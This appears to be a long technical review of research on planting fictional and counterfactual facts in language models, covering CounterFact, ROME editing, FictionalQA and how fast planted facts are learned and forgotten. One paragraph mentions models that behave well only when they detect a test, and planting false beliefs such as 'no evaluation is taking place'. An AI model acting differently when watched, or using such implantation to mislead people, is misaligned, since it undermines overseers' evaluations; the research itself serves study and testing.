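# Novel fictional facts and counterfactual facts as planted knowledge in language models

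## The two kinds of planted fact

A planted fact, also called an injected fact, is one that experimenters add to a language model's training data. There are two main kinds. A fictional fact is about an invented person, place, thing or event that doesn't appear in the model's earlier training data. A counterfactual fact is a false claim about a real subject that contradicts a true one the model has already learned. With both kinds, experimenters know where the model learned the fact, which they can rarely establish for the rest of its knowledge.

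### Why experimenters plant facts

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, from far more text than anyone could read. Nobody can therefore say with confidence which documents taught it a given fact, such as the capital of a country. This makes it hard to test methods for finding those documents, since a test needs a known right answer. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) addressed this by picking facts the model did not know, turning each into training examples and training the model until it had memorised them. With a few caveats, they then knew which examples had taught the model each fact.

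Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) point out in *FictionalQA* that it is also hard to count how often a real fact occurs in training, and that without this count one cannot say how much exposure a model needs to learn the fact. They therefore generated news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries about fictional events, written to look like ordinary web text. An experimenter who adds these documents to the training data controls the count.

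Other researchers plant a fact because they want the model to believe it. In AI safety, one concern is that a model that can tell it is being tested may behave well only during the test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, give this as a reason for making a model believe something false, for example that no evaluation is taking place. Researchers who work on keeping models up to date have a different reason, since a new fact often has to replace an old one. An invented person with an invented birthplace is of little use for either purpose, so these researchers use false or changed facts about real things.

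### Triples, cloze prompts and the prior

Most experiments reduce a fact to a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). To test whether a model knows a triple, researchers turn it into a cloze prompt, a sentence with the answer missing, and see how the model completes it. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced an early and widely used test of this kind, which scores a model by how high it ranks the right word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary. A good score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it appears. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, dropped steeply when researchers added irrelevant statements or a negation to the prompts, and that the model could guess some answers from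 shallow cues in the wording.

Given a cloze prompt, a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, written p(o | s, r), the probability of the object given the subject and the relation. The prior is this set of probabilities before the experimenters plant anything. If the model has learned the true answer, the prior is concentrated on it, but if the subject is unfamiliar, the prior is spread over whatever answers suit the relation. There is no sharp line between these cases, so any threshold an experimenter picks for knowledge is to some extent a convention. Akyürek and colleagues, for example, ask whether a model that produces an assertion with 10 per cent probability "knows" it.

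### Fictional and counterfactual facts

The running example starts from a true statement in *In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025), that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French film actress, is French. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to turn statements like this into imaginary ones that follow the same logic but are as different as possible from the original. It produced the fictional fact "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". A counterfactual fact keeps Darrieux and changes the language, for example "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English".

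The two sentences have the same form, and a model could learn either from the same number of documents, but the model's prior differs. For Darrieux, the model had an original answer before planting, and English has to become more probable than that answer. For Myrthil, there is no original answer, but the model has to attach a fact to a name it has no stored associations for, and the name of the language is also new.

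Fictional facts vary in how much of them is invented. In another of the generated sentences, Zara Zorin produces amazing music on the theremin, which is a real instrument, so only the subject is new. At the opposite extreme, one of Akyürek and colleagues' datasets randomly joins numbered entities ("entity-4") by ordinary relations, which leaves a model nothing to infer from. Even when the subject is invented, a model's prior may favor the right answer. Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue, for example, is contained in the name, so a model could answer correctly by copying the first word of the prompt.

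Counterfactual facts also vary in how strongly they conflict with the model's prior. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sorted false claims by plausibility in *Believe It or Not*. One of the milder claims, that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022, contradicts some training text but nothing basic about the world. A technical falsehood, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, looks plausible until inspected. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law is among the least plausible. All three are counterfactual facts in the sense used here, provided the model knows the truth in each case, but a result about one may not hold for another.

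The distinction is older than most of this work. *Facts as Experts*, a 2020 study of a language model with a separate, editable memory for facts, reported that the model took up new facts easily as long as they did not contradict its training text. When the researchers replaced correct answers with similar wrong ones, the model made nearly twice as many errors as on the unmodified questions. *Facts as Experts* attributed this difficulty to the conflict between the memory and what the rest of the network had already learned. Yet Hou, An and colleagues (2026) wrote in *From Memorization to Absorption* that earlier work tends to omit one of the two tasks or conflate them.

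### What a CounterFact record holds

Many counterfactual facts in the literature come from one dataset, CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, published with 21,919 records. Each record starts from a true triple whose subject and object both have entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The false object is a draw from the objects that occur with the same relation elsewhere, so that a city replaces a city and a language replaces a language. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow:

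| Part of the record | Content for Gazi University |
|---|---|
| Subject and relation | Gazi University; location of headquarters |
| True object | Ankara |
| False object | Glasgow |
| Main prompt | "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" |
| Two paraphrases | for example "Gazi University is headquartered in" |
| Ten prompts about neighbouring subjects | the headquarters of the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society and others that really are in Ankara |
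| Prompts for free text | for example "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by" |

The paraphrases show whether a change holds when the prompt is worded differently. The neighbouring subjects show whether it also affects facts about other subjects. After a clean edit, for example, the model should still place the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara. A record also includes reference texts, but they don't contain the false fact. They are Wikipedia articles about other things that share the false object, in this case a headquarters in Glasgow.

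The CounterFact record contains no document from which a model could learn that Gazi University is in Glasgow. Meng and colleagues didn't need one, because they built CounterFact to test direct weight editing, which changes a fact by computing a targeted change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted harder cases than those in existing tests, which often used changes to which the model already assigned a high probability. Anyone who wants to train a model on CounterFact facts has to write the documents first, and the results depend on the writing as well as on the facts.

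A second limitation is that some of the test records are not counterfactual for the model being edited. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used in the main experiments, already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 22 per cent of the records. For the larger GPT-J, the share was 16 per cent. The planted answers in those records are false, but they do not contradict what the model had learned, so they fall outside the definition of a counterfactual fact. Newer models have presumably learned more of the true answers, but this needs to be measured.

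### Two kinds in between

Real facts that the model has not learned resemble fictional facts, since there is no established answer to displace. Akyürek and colleagues used them in one of their datasets, and Hou and colleagues built a collection of 776 documents from passages about which their model could answer no questions and from wiki pages newer than its training data. Such facts are more realistic than fictional ones, but it is less certain that the model learned them from the planted document. A model can answer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii because a document stated it, or because it inferred this from a mention of Honolulu. The correct answer may also already be almost as probable as the model's top answer, in which case the planted document adds only the small increase needed to rank it first.

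A new fact about a known entity, such as an invented name for Danielle Darrieux's childhood pet, adds something to a real subject without contradicting what the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues use the false claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025, after their model's training data ends. Sutradhar and Roger, who use the same category, say the model has no prior to overcome in such cases. They are right that no original answer exists, but the prior can still matter. The real events that Slocum and colleagues chose to contradict were mostly surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so the model often favored the false version before it was planted.

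One dataset can mix these categories. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, simulate events of the 2030s, including one with an invented subject and a real object, in which Typhoon Kael strikes Japan. They separate new entities from existing ones, and only for existing entities do the wrong answers the model should avoid include an outdated one. Real updates are also mixed. *WikiFactDiff* (2024), a dataset of changes in Wikidata between January 2021 and February 2023, contains new, obsolete and unchanged facts, and covers both replaced answers and new entities. Like a counterfactual fact, a replacement has an original answer, but the new answer is true and the original used to be true.

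Even a single document can mix the two kinds of fact. Hou and colleagues made their counterfactual set by rewriting pages about real subjects to change every name and date. In one rewritten page, the video game *Resident Evil Village* becomes the sequel to a game called *Voidwalker*. The question "What is the sequel to Voidwalker?" is therefore in a set about overwriting what the model has already learned, but the model had no original answer to overwrite because *Voidwalker* is an invented game.

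### Three ways of planting

Experimenters can plant a fact during pretraining by mixing documents that contain it into the ordinary text. Chang and colleagues did this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), using Wikipedia-style descriptions of fictional entities. Of the three ways to plant a fact, this is the closest to how a model ordinarily acquires knowledge, but it requires access to a pretraining run.

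More often, experimenters take a pretrained model and train it further. Continued pretraining still has the model predict the next word in plain documents. Fine-tuning in the narrower sense uses examples in another format, such as questions with answers. The mix of training data varies between studies. Kirchenbauer and colleagues limited their fictional documents to 5 per cent of each training batch and filled the rest with ordinary web text, because at 50 or 100 per cent the model appeared to memorise the wording without learning facts it could use elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 synthetic documents about a single false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

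Direct weight editing involves no training documents. ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats one weight matrix W in the middle of the network as a lookup table, in which a vector that stands for the subject (the key) retrieves a vector that stands for what the model knows about it (the value). The method first computes the key k\* by averaging the network's activity at the last piece of the subject's name over several short contexts. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new object without changing its general idea of what the subject is. Finally it replaces W with

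Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ,

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text and Λ is a vector chosen so that the new matrix returns v\* for k\*. Among all the matrices that do so, this one disturbs the other stored associations least, by a least-squares measure. An edit of GPT-2 XL took about two seconds. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, extends the approach to thousands of facts at once.

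A result from editing need not hold for training. Slocum and colleagues planted the same 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, once by training on synthetic documents and once with AlphaEdit, a more recent editing method. After document training, the model usually applied the false fact in related tasks and, unless the claim was egregiously false, defended it when challenged. After editing, it often learned one aspect of the fact without connecting it to anything else. The comparison slightly disadvantages AlphaEdit, which works on single statements, because the facts were detailed stories that the researchers had to split into clauses. It is still reason enough not to assume that a finding about CounterFact edits applies to document training.

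The choice between fictional and counterfactual facts depends on four questions. How much training does a model need before it gives the planted answer? How much does learning that answer damage the model's other knowledge? Does the fact survive further training on unrelated text, and if a counterfactual fact is lost, does the original answer return? Does a planted fact behave like a natural fact, one the model learned from its ordinary training text?

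## Building comparable sets of facts and checking what the model already knows

A fair comparison needs fictional and counterfactual facts that differ in the model's prior and in as little else as possible. Experimenters can build such sets in five steps. They measure the model's prior for a list of true facts, keep the facts it knows firmly, derive the planted versions from each, match those versions, and ask the test questions of a copy of the model that was not trained on the planted documents. The running example is Gazi University, which is in Ankara but which CounterFact falsely places in Glasgow. The probabilities in this example are illustrative.

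### Finding facts the model knows firmly

One correct completion is weak evidence of knowledge, so experimenters should ask for each fact in several wordings. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model that has learned where Astrid Lindgren was born from one that guesses Sweden because her name sounds Swedish. The paper examines the 1,209 CounterFact items that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, which earlier work had treated as known facts. In 510 of them, the model probably relied on a shortcut like this. In 365 (the two counts may overlap), the subject was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised the fact. A false answer planted for one of these items contradicts only a guess, which may be easier to displace than a learned answer.

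In their test, a prediction is confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases. They then rule out three cues that could produce the right answer without knowledge: an overlap between the answer and the subject's name, a nationality that the name suggests, and a bias in the wording, such as a tendency to complete "was born in" with London whoever the subject is. The subject must also be popular, measured by Wikipedia page views, because models are more likely to have memorised facts about popular subjects. For a counterfactual set, experimenters should tighten the first criterion and require the true answer to rank first, because otherwise the model's original answer is something else.

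Across seven relations, Saynova and colleagues found only 191 facts that passed for GPT-2 XL and 601 for Llama 2 13B, a larger model from Meta. These counts understate what the models know, because the researchers preferred clean examples to a complete list. Different models also know different facts, so a set built for one model may not be counterfactual for another.

Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would be a poor fact for testing what a model knows, because her name alone suggests French. An experimenter can check for this problem by substituting an invented name of the same kind and seeing how far the probability falls. Suppose the model gives Ankara an average probability of 0.80 across five prompts about the location of Gazi University, but only 0.22 for an invented university with a Turkish-sounding name. The name then explains some of the model's confidence but not most of it, so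 the experimenter can keep the fact.

Matching two sets of facts only on the prior probability a model gives them may leave one set easier to dislodge than the other. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used the internal activity of 12 models to estimate how strongly each one supports a statement. They also estimated how often that support survives when the statement follows another one that the model does not reject. They paired statements with similar initial support and challenged the models on them three times in conversation. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject area, the models' answers changed more, on average, for the statements with less robust support, but the effects were small and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

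### Deriving the planted versions

The counterfactual version is taken from CounterFact and places Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow. The fictional version keeps the relation and the answer but replaces the subject with an invented one, such as "Durkavi University". A new fact about a known entity is harder to derive. A university has one headquarters, so any new location contradicts the old one, and the experimenter has to use a different relation, for example "Gazi University's chess club played its first away match in Glasgow". The fictional set should then include the same sentence about Durkavi University, so that each relation occurs with both a real and an invented subject.

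The novel statements of Clemente and colleagues show how asking for statements as different as possible from the originals can go wrong. They include a person born "amidst the Elvish" and a Floating Academia of Zephyria reached through the Cloud Realms. The conflicting statements came from CounterFact, so the two sets differ in genre and vocabulary as well as in whether they contradict anything.

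Another design uses the same invented subject for both kinds of fact. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) taught models 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, using ten paraphrased sentences for each. It later rewrote every sentence with a new answer and continued training. The subject, wording and number of documents stay the same in both phases, and the experimenter knows exactly how much training supports the original answer. But the model learns that answer during a short period of fine-tuning and may hold it less firmly than one it saw many times in pretraining, so this design can supplement a comparison with real subjects but cannot replace it.

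### Inventing names and screening them

A random string of letters would be new to the model, but it would also look unlike any real name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, instead generated names from the letter patterns of real cities, countries, drugs, diseases and words. Their generator is a Markov chain over pairs of characters, which gives a name c₁c₂…cₙ the probability

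P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(cₙ | cₙ₋₁),

where each factor after the first is the share of cases in which that character follows the previous one in the real names. This produced statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

Some generated names turn out to be real, so the next step is to screen them. Dies and colleagues, who reused these datasets, describe the checks. The creators looked up places in GeoNames, a geographical database, and then searched the web for them. They checked drug and disease names against biomedical databases, and they checked invented words against several English word lists. They removed any matches and paired the remaining names at random.

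An invented name that passes the check can still hint at an answer. The ending of Norminsk is common in Russian city names, so a model may favor Russia before any fact is planted. Saynova and colleagues put invented names into prompts and collected 8,352 prompt-answer pairs in which GPT-2 XL was confident and a single cue, such as the form of the name, could explain the answer.

Experimenters can check more directly if they know what the model trained on. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, studied the Pythia models, which trained only on the Pile, a public collection of text. They asked another language model to invent names with backgrounds similar to the real ones, so an Australian cyclist's name was replaced with an Australian-sounding one. They counted how often a sample of the real and invented names appeared in the Pile. Across relations, the median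 count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented ones.

These medians show that the method usually works, but the researchers checked only a sample of the invented names, and up to half of that sample can have counts above the median. Each count also covers only one spelling of the full name. A model may have seen no text about an invented cyclist and still have learned a lot about other people with the same surname. The training data for most current models are not public, and a web search is a poor substitute because it shows only what is online now. Dies and colleagues accept this limit. They treat the names as deliberately unfamiliar but do not claim that they are absent from the training data.

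Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented names to simulate missing knowledge, but they say researchers still need to check whether models represent statements about these names as they represent ordinary unknown facts. They suggest using events from after the training data ends, which are real but new to the model. Experimenters could add a small set of these to see whether the results for invented names also hold for real events.

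### Matching the answers and the documents

The prior probability of the planted answer should be about the same in every version. For Gazi University, the original answer takes up most of the probability, so little is left for Glasgow. An invented university with an English-sounding name might start with Glasgow at 0.03, thirty times as high. The Turkish-sounding name helps here, because most of the probability goes to Turkish cities:

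| Version | Planted statement | Prior for Ankara | Prior for Glasgow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The headquarters of Gazi University is in Glasgow | 0.80 | 0.0010 |
| Fictional | The headquarters of Durkavi University is in Glasgow | 0.22 | 0.0012 |
| New fact about a known entity | Gazi University's chess club played its first away match in Glasgow | 0.10 | 0.0015 |

The planted answers now start with almost equal probabilities. The remaining difference in the Ankara column is the one the experiment is meant to study. For a whole set of facts, experimenters can use a program to choose the pairs. Dies and colleagues, for example, formed as many non-overlapping pairs as possible while minimizing the total difference in probability within pairs.

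The length of the answer also matters. Training lowers a model's loss, which for an answer of probability p is −ln p. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the losses of an answer's tokens add up. Suppose the experimenter had put Durkavi University in an invented city, Norvimbek, instead of Glasgow. If Glasgow is a single token with probability 0.001, its loss is 6.9. Norvimbek might take four tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.1, giving it a total probability of one in ten million and a loss of 16.1.

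If each training document lowers the loss by 1.5 for both facts, and a fact counts as learned once its answer reaches a probability of 0.5 (a loss of 0.7), the model learns the counterfactual fact after five documents and the fictional one after eleven. The experimenter would conclude that fictional facts take about twice as long to learn, although the loss fell equally fast for both. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens reverses the bias, because Norvimbek would then start at 4.0 and Glasgow at 6.9.

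An answer that the model can copy from the prompt causes the opposite error. If the model gives "Sylvan" a probability of 0.2 as Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue before training, one document is enough under the same assumptions. The simplest remedy for these errors is to use the same real answers in both sets, each equally often.

The scoring rule can also favor one kind of fact. Suppose training has raised the probability of Glasgow to 0.30 for both universities and reduced all other answers in proportion. For Gazi University, Ankara is still the top answer at 0.56. For Durkavi University, Ankara has fallen to 0.15, and Glasgow ranks first if no other city is above 0.30. Scoring only the top answer would then count the fictional fact as learned and the counterfactual one as not learned, although the planted answer is equally probable for both. It is therefore best to report both the probability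 and the rank of the planted answer.

The documents for the two kinds of fact also need to match. One way to do this is to write a single set and swap only the subject's name, which keeps equal the number of documents, their length and the number of times they state the fact. The two sets would not be comparable if one kind of fact appeared in bare sentences and the other in varied articles. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that models improved less on questions about fictional events when trained on structured outlines than when trained on news stories, blog posts or other finished documents. The set of outlines was also much smaller, so it was repeated more often during training, and the format may therefore not be the only cause.

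Both kinds of fact also need the same form of question. Davidson and colleagues ask a model to produce an answer, to confirm a correct one and to reject a wrong one. Their models could judge planted facts before they could produce them. They also ask control questions about real things, such as the cure for a real disease, to check whether a model has started giving the planted answer to everything.

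### What an untrained copy can guess

Before planting any facts, the experimenter asks the original model all the test questions. FictionalQA, a dataset by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, shows why this is necessary even when every event is invented. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write 100 short premises, expand each into an outline of people, places and dates, and turn each outline into 15 documents in five styles. They gave the model a year and some random words for each premise to add variety, and told it to avoid time travel, space travel and other science-fiction themes.

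GPT-4o then wrote five questions for each document, 7,500 in all, and tried to answer them twice, once with the document and once without. The researchers kept only questions that it could not answer without the document and removed those with identical wording, which left 3,036. Some questions still overlapped, since two differently worded questions about the same event can both have the answer "Lake Ypsilon".

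Even after the filter, some answers in the final test could be guessed. The researchers turned the questions into multiple-choice ones with four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent. Before training on any of the documents, Llama 3.1 8B, another Meta model, scored 31.9 per cent on questions about the events it would train on and 30.5 per cent on questions about held-out events. One likely reason is that the wrong options came from the answers to other questions, so some are easy to rule out. "Western and Eastern" is an option in almost a third of the questions, including one that asks who discovered a phenomenon called the Waterfall Whisper. In other questions, a wrong option is too close to the right one. One question offers both "shared suffering" and "shared suffering and humanity" and counts only the first as correct.

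Training raised the scores by 13.4 percentage points to 45.3 per cent for events in the training documents, and by 12.9 points to 43.4 per cent for the held-out events, whose facts the model had never seen. Training on web text alone produced no such gain, so the fictional documents must have caused it. But they seem to have taught the model mostly what answers in this dataset look like, and very little of the gain is clearly due to individual facts. Simple overlap in words and names between the two groups of documents could not explain the effect. Without the held-out events, the researchers might have attributed the whole 13.4-point gain to learned facts.

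Experimenters should hold back some facts of both kinds, fictional and counterfactual, from training and subtract the gain on these from the gain on the trained facts. They should also run the blind test on the model they plan to train, using the final form of the questions. In FictionalQA, GPT-4o answered open questions in the blind test, while the Llama and Gemma models later answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers have since released a version with newly written wrong options and several blind attempts per question, but their published experiments use the older version.

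Counterfactual questions start from a different baseline from fictional ones. If a multiple-choice question about Gazi University includes Ankara, the true answer, an untrained copy will almost always choose it and score close to zero, well below chance. The equivalent fictional question may start at 30 per cent. A final score of 45 per cent would then be a much larger change for the counterfactual fact, so experimenters should report scores before and after training.

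### Sorting statements automatically

Clemente and colleagues tested whether a classifier could identify in advance whether a statement is familiar to a model, novel or in conflict with what the model has learned. They passed each statement through GPT-2 and recorded its activations, the outputs of its internal units. They also computed the gradients, which indicate how training on the statement would change the model, without updating the weights. For every layer they took simple statistics, such as the mean, maximum and quartiles, and trained standard classifiers on them. The best reported classifier was right 94.7 per cent of the time for the pretrained model and 99.5 per cent for a model fine-tuned on the familiar facts. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned case is easier because a model that has overfitted to the familiar facts has almost no gradient on them.

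The novel statements are about Elvish births and Cloud Realms, so the classifier may partly be detecting odd names, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The test on the pretrained model used 600 familiar statements, 1,000 conflicting ones and 1,000 novel ones. A classifier that recognised the novel statements by their vocabulary and labelled all the others as conflicting would be right 77 per cent of the time. To do better, it has to distinguish statements like "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" from the same sentence with "English", and odd names don't help with that.

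It is less clear whether the classifier detects conflict or just improbable answers. In a follow-up test that used only the model's output, the researchers reached 85 per cent accuracy on the pretrained model with four numbers, the probabilities of the last few tokens and of the full statement. More detailed output features raised this to 98 per cent. But a false answer about an obscure subject is also improbable, even if the model never learned the true one. The conflicting class probably contained such cases. The researchers could extract only 600 known facts from the pretrained model, so if each of the 1,000 conflicting statements came from a different fact, at least 400 contradicted nothing the model was known to have learned.

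Other evidence suggests that models do represent unfamiliar subjects differently, even when their names are ordinary. Srinivas and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations at the end of each name to tell real subjects from invented ones with similar backgrounds. For models with more than two billion parameters, the classifiers usually scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did worst on people's places of birth and death, where the invented names also occurred most often in the Pile. The classifiers may have detected familiarity, or the kinds of names that a language model tends to invent.

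A better test of Clemente and colleagues' method would vary the name and the answer separately. It would include ordinary invented names with common answers, odd names with common answers, and real names with odd answers, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is Sylvan". The most informative group would be false statements about real subjects for which the model does not know the true answer. A classifier that detects conflict should label these as novel, while one that detects improbable answers should label them as conflicting.

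## How fast each kind is learned

The experiments that come closest to comparing counterfactual and fictional facts disagree about which kind a model learns faster. Counterfactual facts could take longer to learn because the model has to displace its original answer, but fictional facts could also be slow to learn because their subjects are unfamiliar.

### What one training step does

A language model computes a score zᵢ for each possible answer i and converts the scores into probabilities:

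pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or the log-odds. If a training document contains the planted answer t, the loss is

L = −ln pₜ = −zₜ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The derivative of the last term with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ, and −zₜ contributes −1 for the planted answer only. This gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ,

where the target yᵢ is 1 for the planted answer and 0 for all others. Training moves the scores against this gradient. It raises the planted answer's score in proportion to 1 − pₜ and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to that answer's own probability.

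To illustrate with made-up probabilities, suppose an experimenter plants the claim that Danielle Darrieux was born in Aberdeen. The model initially gives her real birthplace, Bordeaux, a probability of 0.9 and Aberdeen 0.001. To make the two equally likely, training must shift the log-odds by ln(0.9/0.001) = ln 900 ≈ 6.8. For an invented actress, Aberdeen might start at 0.01 and its strongest rival at 0.05, so the required shift is only ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

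The first gap is about four times as large, but closing it takes fewer than four times as many steps. Suppose each step changes every score by the size of its gradient, and many unlikely towns share the rest of the probability. In the first step, training raises Aberdeen's score by 0.999 and lowers Bordeaux's by 0.9, so the gap for Darrieux narrows by about 1.9. For the invented actress, the gap narrows by only 0.99 + 0.05 ≈ 1.0.

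| Step | Darrieux: Aberdeen | Darrieux: Bordeaux | Invented actress: Aberdeen | Invented actress: strongest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.782 | 0.027 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.611 | 0.067 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.093 | 0.434 | 0.155 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.234 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.179 | 0.464 | 0.022 |
| 6 | 0.576 | 0.115 | 0.597 | 0.016 |

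Aberdeen becomes the most likely answer at step 5 for Darrieux and at step 2 for the invented actress, but its probability passes 0.5 at step 6 for both. For Darrieux, the other towns have little probability left once Bordeaux's has collapsed. For the invented actress, the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely towns, and training barely lowers it for each one. The counterfactual fact therefore takes two and a half times as long to learn when measured by rank, but the same time when measured by the 0.5 threshold.

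Real training changes an answer's score indirectly, by changing the model's weights, and an unfamiliar subject can slow this down. If a model has already learned about Darrieux, it turns her name into an internal representation of a particular person, and training can attach a new birthplace to that representation. An invented name is made of word pieces that also occur in other names. The model first has to learn that this combination refers to a particular person, so each document may change the answer's score by less.

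### Unfamiliar subjects and half-known answers

Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, tested whether an invented subject affects learning when the facts don't contradict what the model knows. They paired real subjects with invented ones, for example a comb jelly from the Red Sea with an invented species from the Aldabra Atoll, and fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on 20 facts at a time. Whether the subject was real or invented made little difference to accuracy. This is some evidence that an unfamiliar subject does little to hinder learning, but Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy after training, and two sets of facts can reach the same accuracy at different speeds. A model may also know so little about a rare comb jelly that the real subject is almost as unfamiliar as the invented one.

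Other features of the facts mattered more. The models learned numbers less well than categories, and they learned more from questions with answers than from encyclopedia-style articles of similar length. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though training increased too. If two sets of planted facts differ in any of these respects, the difference could easily hide an effect of conflict or be mistaken for one.

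The starting probability of the answer has a clearer effect. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 800 pairs of medical terms and their codes, such as ataxia and HP:0001251. Before training, they sampled 50 answers from the model for each term. If at least one was right, they counted the pair as latent knowledge, even if the model's most probable answer was wrong. The model learned the latent pairs in 2.9 epochs (passes through the training data) on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. Within the latent group, it needed 1.0 epoch for pairs it had answered correctly in at least a tenth of the samples and 3.4 for the rest.

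The log-odds account predicts this, since an answer that starts higher has less far to rise. By contrast, how often the term itself appeared in biomedical articles had no significant effect on speed once the analysis controlled for the other predictors, so a familiar name alone did not seem to help. But a higher number of diseases annotated with the term did predict faster learning, so knowing more about the subject may still matter.

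*Novel-WD* (Méloux and Cerisara, 2024) found a similar pattern with 338 facts newly added to Wikidata. It used prefix-tuning, which trains a few extra vectors that act like a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With one fact per prefix, the open multilingual model BLOOMZ-7.1B learned only about half of the facts. The facts it failed to learn were longer on average, and the original model assigned them lower probability. Longer sentences tend to be less probable, so this result doesn't show whether length or low probability made the facts harder to learn.

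None of these three studies planted counterfactual facts, so they don't show how a strong original answer affects learning. They do provide evidence about the effects of an unfamiliar subject and of how far the model has to shift to give the new answer.

### Fictional facts during pretraining

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang and colleagues tracked the learning of fictional facts step by step. They resumed pretraining OLMo, a model whose intermediate versions and training data are public, from three points between about 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens into its training. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages, then inserted 40 of them once, another 40 ten times word for word, and the remaining 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. Afterwards they continued training on ordinary text.

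Each passage came with 15 test sentences that were missing their final phrase. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. Some tests involved real facts. For example, one passage describes the fortieth government of Mars, and some of its test sentences are about Mars itself, which the model certainly knew about.

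Every exposure sharply raised the log probability of the missing phrase. The rise took several steps to peak because the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) carries part of each update over to later steps. The rise was largest for copied sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined information. The first exposure had the greatest effect, and later ones had roughly equal effects. The similarity of the later effects fits the gradient, because 1 − pₜ stays close to 1 while the answer is improbable. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but models further along in pretraining did not gain more than earlier ones.

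Between exposures, the log probability fell again. Chang and colleagues measured the share R of the total gain that was left t steps after the last peak and found that it fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of t:

ΔR ≈ −a log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

In the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for identical passages and copied test sentences, meaning that the model lost about a quarter of its gain with each tenfold increase in the number of steps. With paraphrased passages, a was 0.21. Identical passages produced larger immediate gains, but the model forgot them faster, so both groups had improved by similar amounts by the end. Paraphrasing also nearly eliminated the difference between results on copied and reworded test sentences. An experimenter who tests only the trained wording, right after an exposure, would overestimate the benefit of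 repetition.

Batch size, the number of text sequences used for each update, also affected the result. When the researchers reduced it from 2,048 to 128, each exposure had a larger effect, probably because the passage made up a larger share of the batch. But *a* rose from 0.25 to 0.31. By extrapolating the curves, they estimated that the whole gain would be gone after about 105 billion tokens with the large batch and 2.8 billion with the small one. Much of this difference arises because the small batch contains a sixteenth as many tokens. In training steps, the estimates are about 25,000 and 11,000. The researchers also reset the optimizer for the small-batch runs, which may have contributed to the difference.

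A result such as "learned after ten exposures" is incomplete without the spacing and the batch size. If the exposures are too far apart, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact. A counterfactual fact would probably need closer spacing during pretraining than a fictional one, because the ordinary text between exposures sometimes repeats the true answer. Chang and colleagues planted no counterfactual facts, so they could not test this.

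### Overwritten and unknown facts in image-and-text models

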